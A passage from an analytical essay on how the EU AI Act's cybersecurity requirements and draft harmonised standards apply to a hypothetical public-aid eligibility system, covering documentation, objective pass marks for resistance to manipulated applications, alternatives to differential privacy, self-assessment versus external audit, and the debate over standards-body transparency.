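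### Documentation

The draft requires instructions for use and a record of the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests. AESIA's list is similar but adds the company's overall security plan. If the records refer to one another, an inspector can trace the adviser threat from the address question to the test result. Inventing such a trail afterwards is much harder than ticking a box to say that the company considered adversarial attacks.

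The instructions are for the town halls, which have to carry out some of the measures themselves.

> Instructions for use: applicants or their advisers may adjust unconfirmed answers to obtain aid. In our tests with 20 attempts per application, this worked for fewer than 1% of applications that deserved refusal. Check 1 in 20 grants by hand. Report groups of near-identical applications to us, because other towns may have received them too.

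AESIA wants the manual to list the system's vulnerabilities and the control for each one. That helps a conscientious administrator, but hundreds of people may have a copy. The company can describe the kind of attack in the manual and keep the successful test inputs in the technical documentation, which it shows only to authorities.

AESIA also suggests that the installation process make administrators confirm that they have read the instructions, but they can confirm this without reading them. Another suggestion, a script that applies the secure settings during installation, protects the town hall even if nobody reads the instructions.

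### Whether acceptance criteria can be objective

The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but judging by the table of contents, its section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long. That leaves little room to set pass marks for systems as different as tumour detectors and systems that award public aid.

The company's rule of 4 in 1,000 is objective in the sense that anyone who repeats the test reaches the same verdict, provided that the documentation describes the testers' knowledge and methods. But a competitor's rule of 40 in 1,000 would be just as repeatable, and there is no agreed measure of security for aid systems that could settle which company is right.

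The company can still give reasons for its number. It could calculate how many households would lose aid at each level, as in the risk entry. It could also give the same altered applications to experienced case handlers. If they wrongly approved 3%, a system that approved fewer than 1% would at least be harder to fool than the process it replaces. However, a trick that fools the model works in every town, while one that fools a case handler may not fool the next. The system should therefore beat the case handlers' result, but doing so doesn't prove that it is safe enough.

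An inspector who disagrees with the number can at least see how the company arrived at it. This is probably as objective as providers can be until shared benchmarks exist.

### When a technique is out of reach

Under the draft's third principle, the provider can use alternative measures when techniques are "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies those measures in the technical documentation.

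Suppose the aid company tries differential privacy with a strong guarantee and finds that the model now misjudges large families three times as often. It could decide that the technique is unattainable for this system. It could instead show applicants the decision and the legal reasons but no numerical score, and remove rare combinations of details from the training data. It would then repeat the membership inference test and report the result. Removing rare combinations might also make the model less accurate for unusual families, so the company would have to check its accuracy for them again.

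The principle does not define what is reasonable or whether a provider may cite lack of money, as a small company might if it could not afford outside testers. Article 15 requires security to suit the risks and circumstances, and an applicant who wrongly loses aid suffers the same harm whatever the company's size. A provider short of money therefore has a better case for choosing a cheaper measure than for taking none.

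The principle also does not specify what happens if no alternative works. Under the AI Act, the company can then sell the system only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who checks the work

For an aid system, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same small company would write the threat model, choose the pass mark, run the test and declare that the system complies. In AESIA's example, colleagues of the people who built the model attack it. AESIA provides a self-assessment questionnaire, but this has the same weakness as the voluntary checklists if nobody else reads the answers.

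Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems may choose to assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, but need an outside body if they do not. Providers of systems for other Annex III uses need no outside body either way, but following the standards gives them a presumption of conformity, which strengthens their position if an authority later objects.

AESIA's other example, a system that records attendance at work, has quarterly internal reviews and a compulsory external audit every year. The company behind the aid system could adopt the same schedule, but the AI Act does not explicitly require annual external audits.

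Public administrations, as buyers, may be in the best position to insist on an independent test, since they can make it a condition of the contract before the system assesses any applicants. A small town hall would struggle to assess the results, and AESIA recognises that local authorities in particular may need to train their staff. But every town receives the same containers, so a region could commission one test for all its towns. The region would still have to check each town's settings and how case handlers use the system.

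### The case against relying on standards, and the reply

In 2024, the legal scholar Federica Casarosa criticised the reliance on standards. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the bodies that write standards for the AI Act. These bodies are private, but their work can determine how companies comply with the Act. According to the Ombudsman, the organisation objected that nobody had published the names of the standards committee's members, the interests they represent or the minutes of its meetings. It also argued that big technology companies dominated the work.

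In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

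The aid system shows why it matters who takes part in setting the standard. Companies that sell such systems have an interest in choosing their own pass marks, while applicants would probably prefer fixed ones. Applicants would also notice sooner that blocking shared internet addresses shuts out people in libraries. But an applicants' group that wanted to comment on the detailed clauses first had to obtain a document that costs almost €150. If the standards bodies skip the formal vote, the group's comments will have to wait for the next version.

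Supporters of standards reply that an imperfect one is better than none. Without harmonised standards, companies must find other ways to demonstrate compliance, which Adam Leon Smith describes as more complex and costly. This is hardest for firms like the aid company, which has no legal department to work out what "appropriate" means. Inspectors' work would also be harder if every provider invented its own procedure.

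This reply is convincing about the order of the steps, because a small company that works through them will probably find weaknesses such as the address question, and it can start with AESIA's guide before the standard is ready. The reply is less convincing about the presumption of conformity. If the final standard lets each provider choose its own pass mark, a company could set a very lenient one, meet it and benefit from the presumption. A weak standard could in that respect be worse than none, because without a standard the company would have to persuade the authority that its pass mark was strict enough. The Commission could prevent this during its review by requiring providers to justify their pass marks by the harm a successful attack would do.
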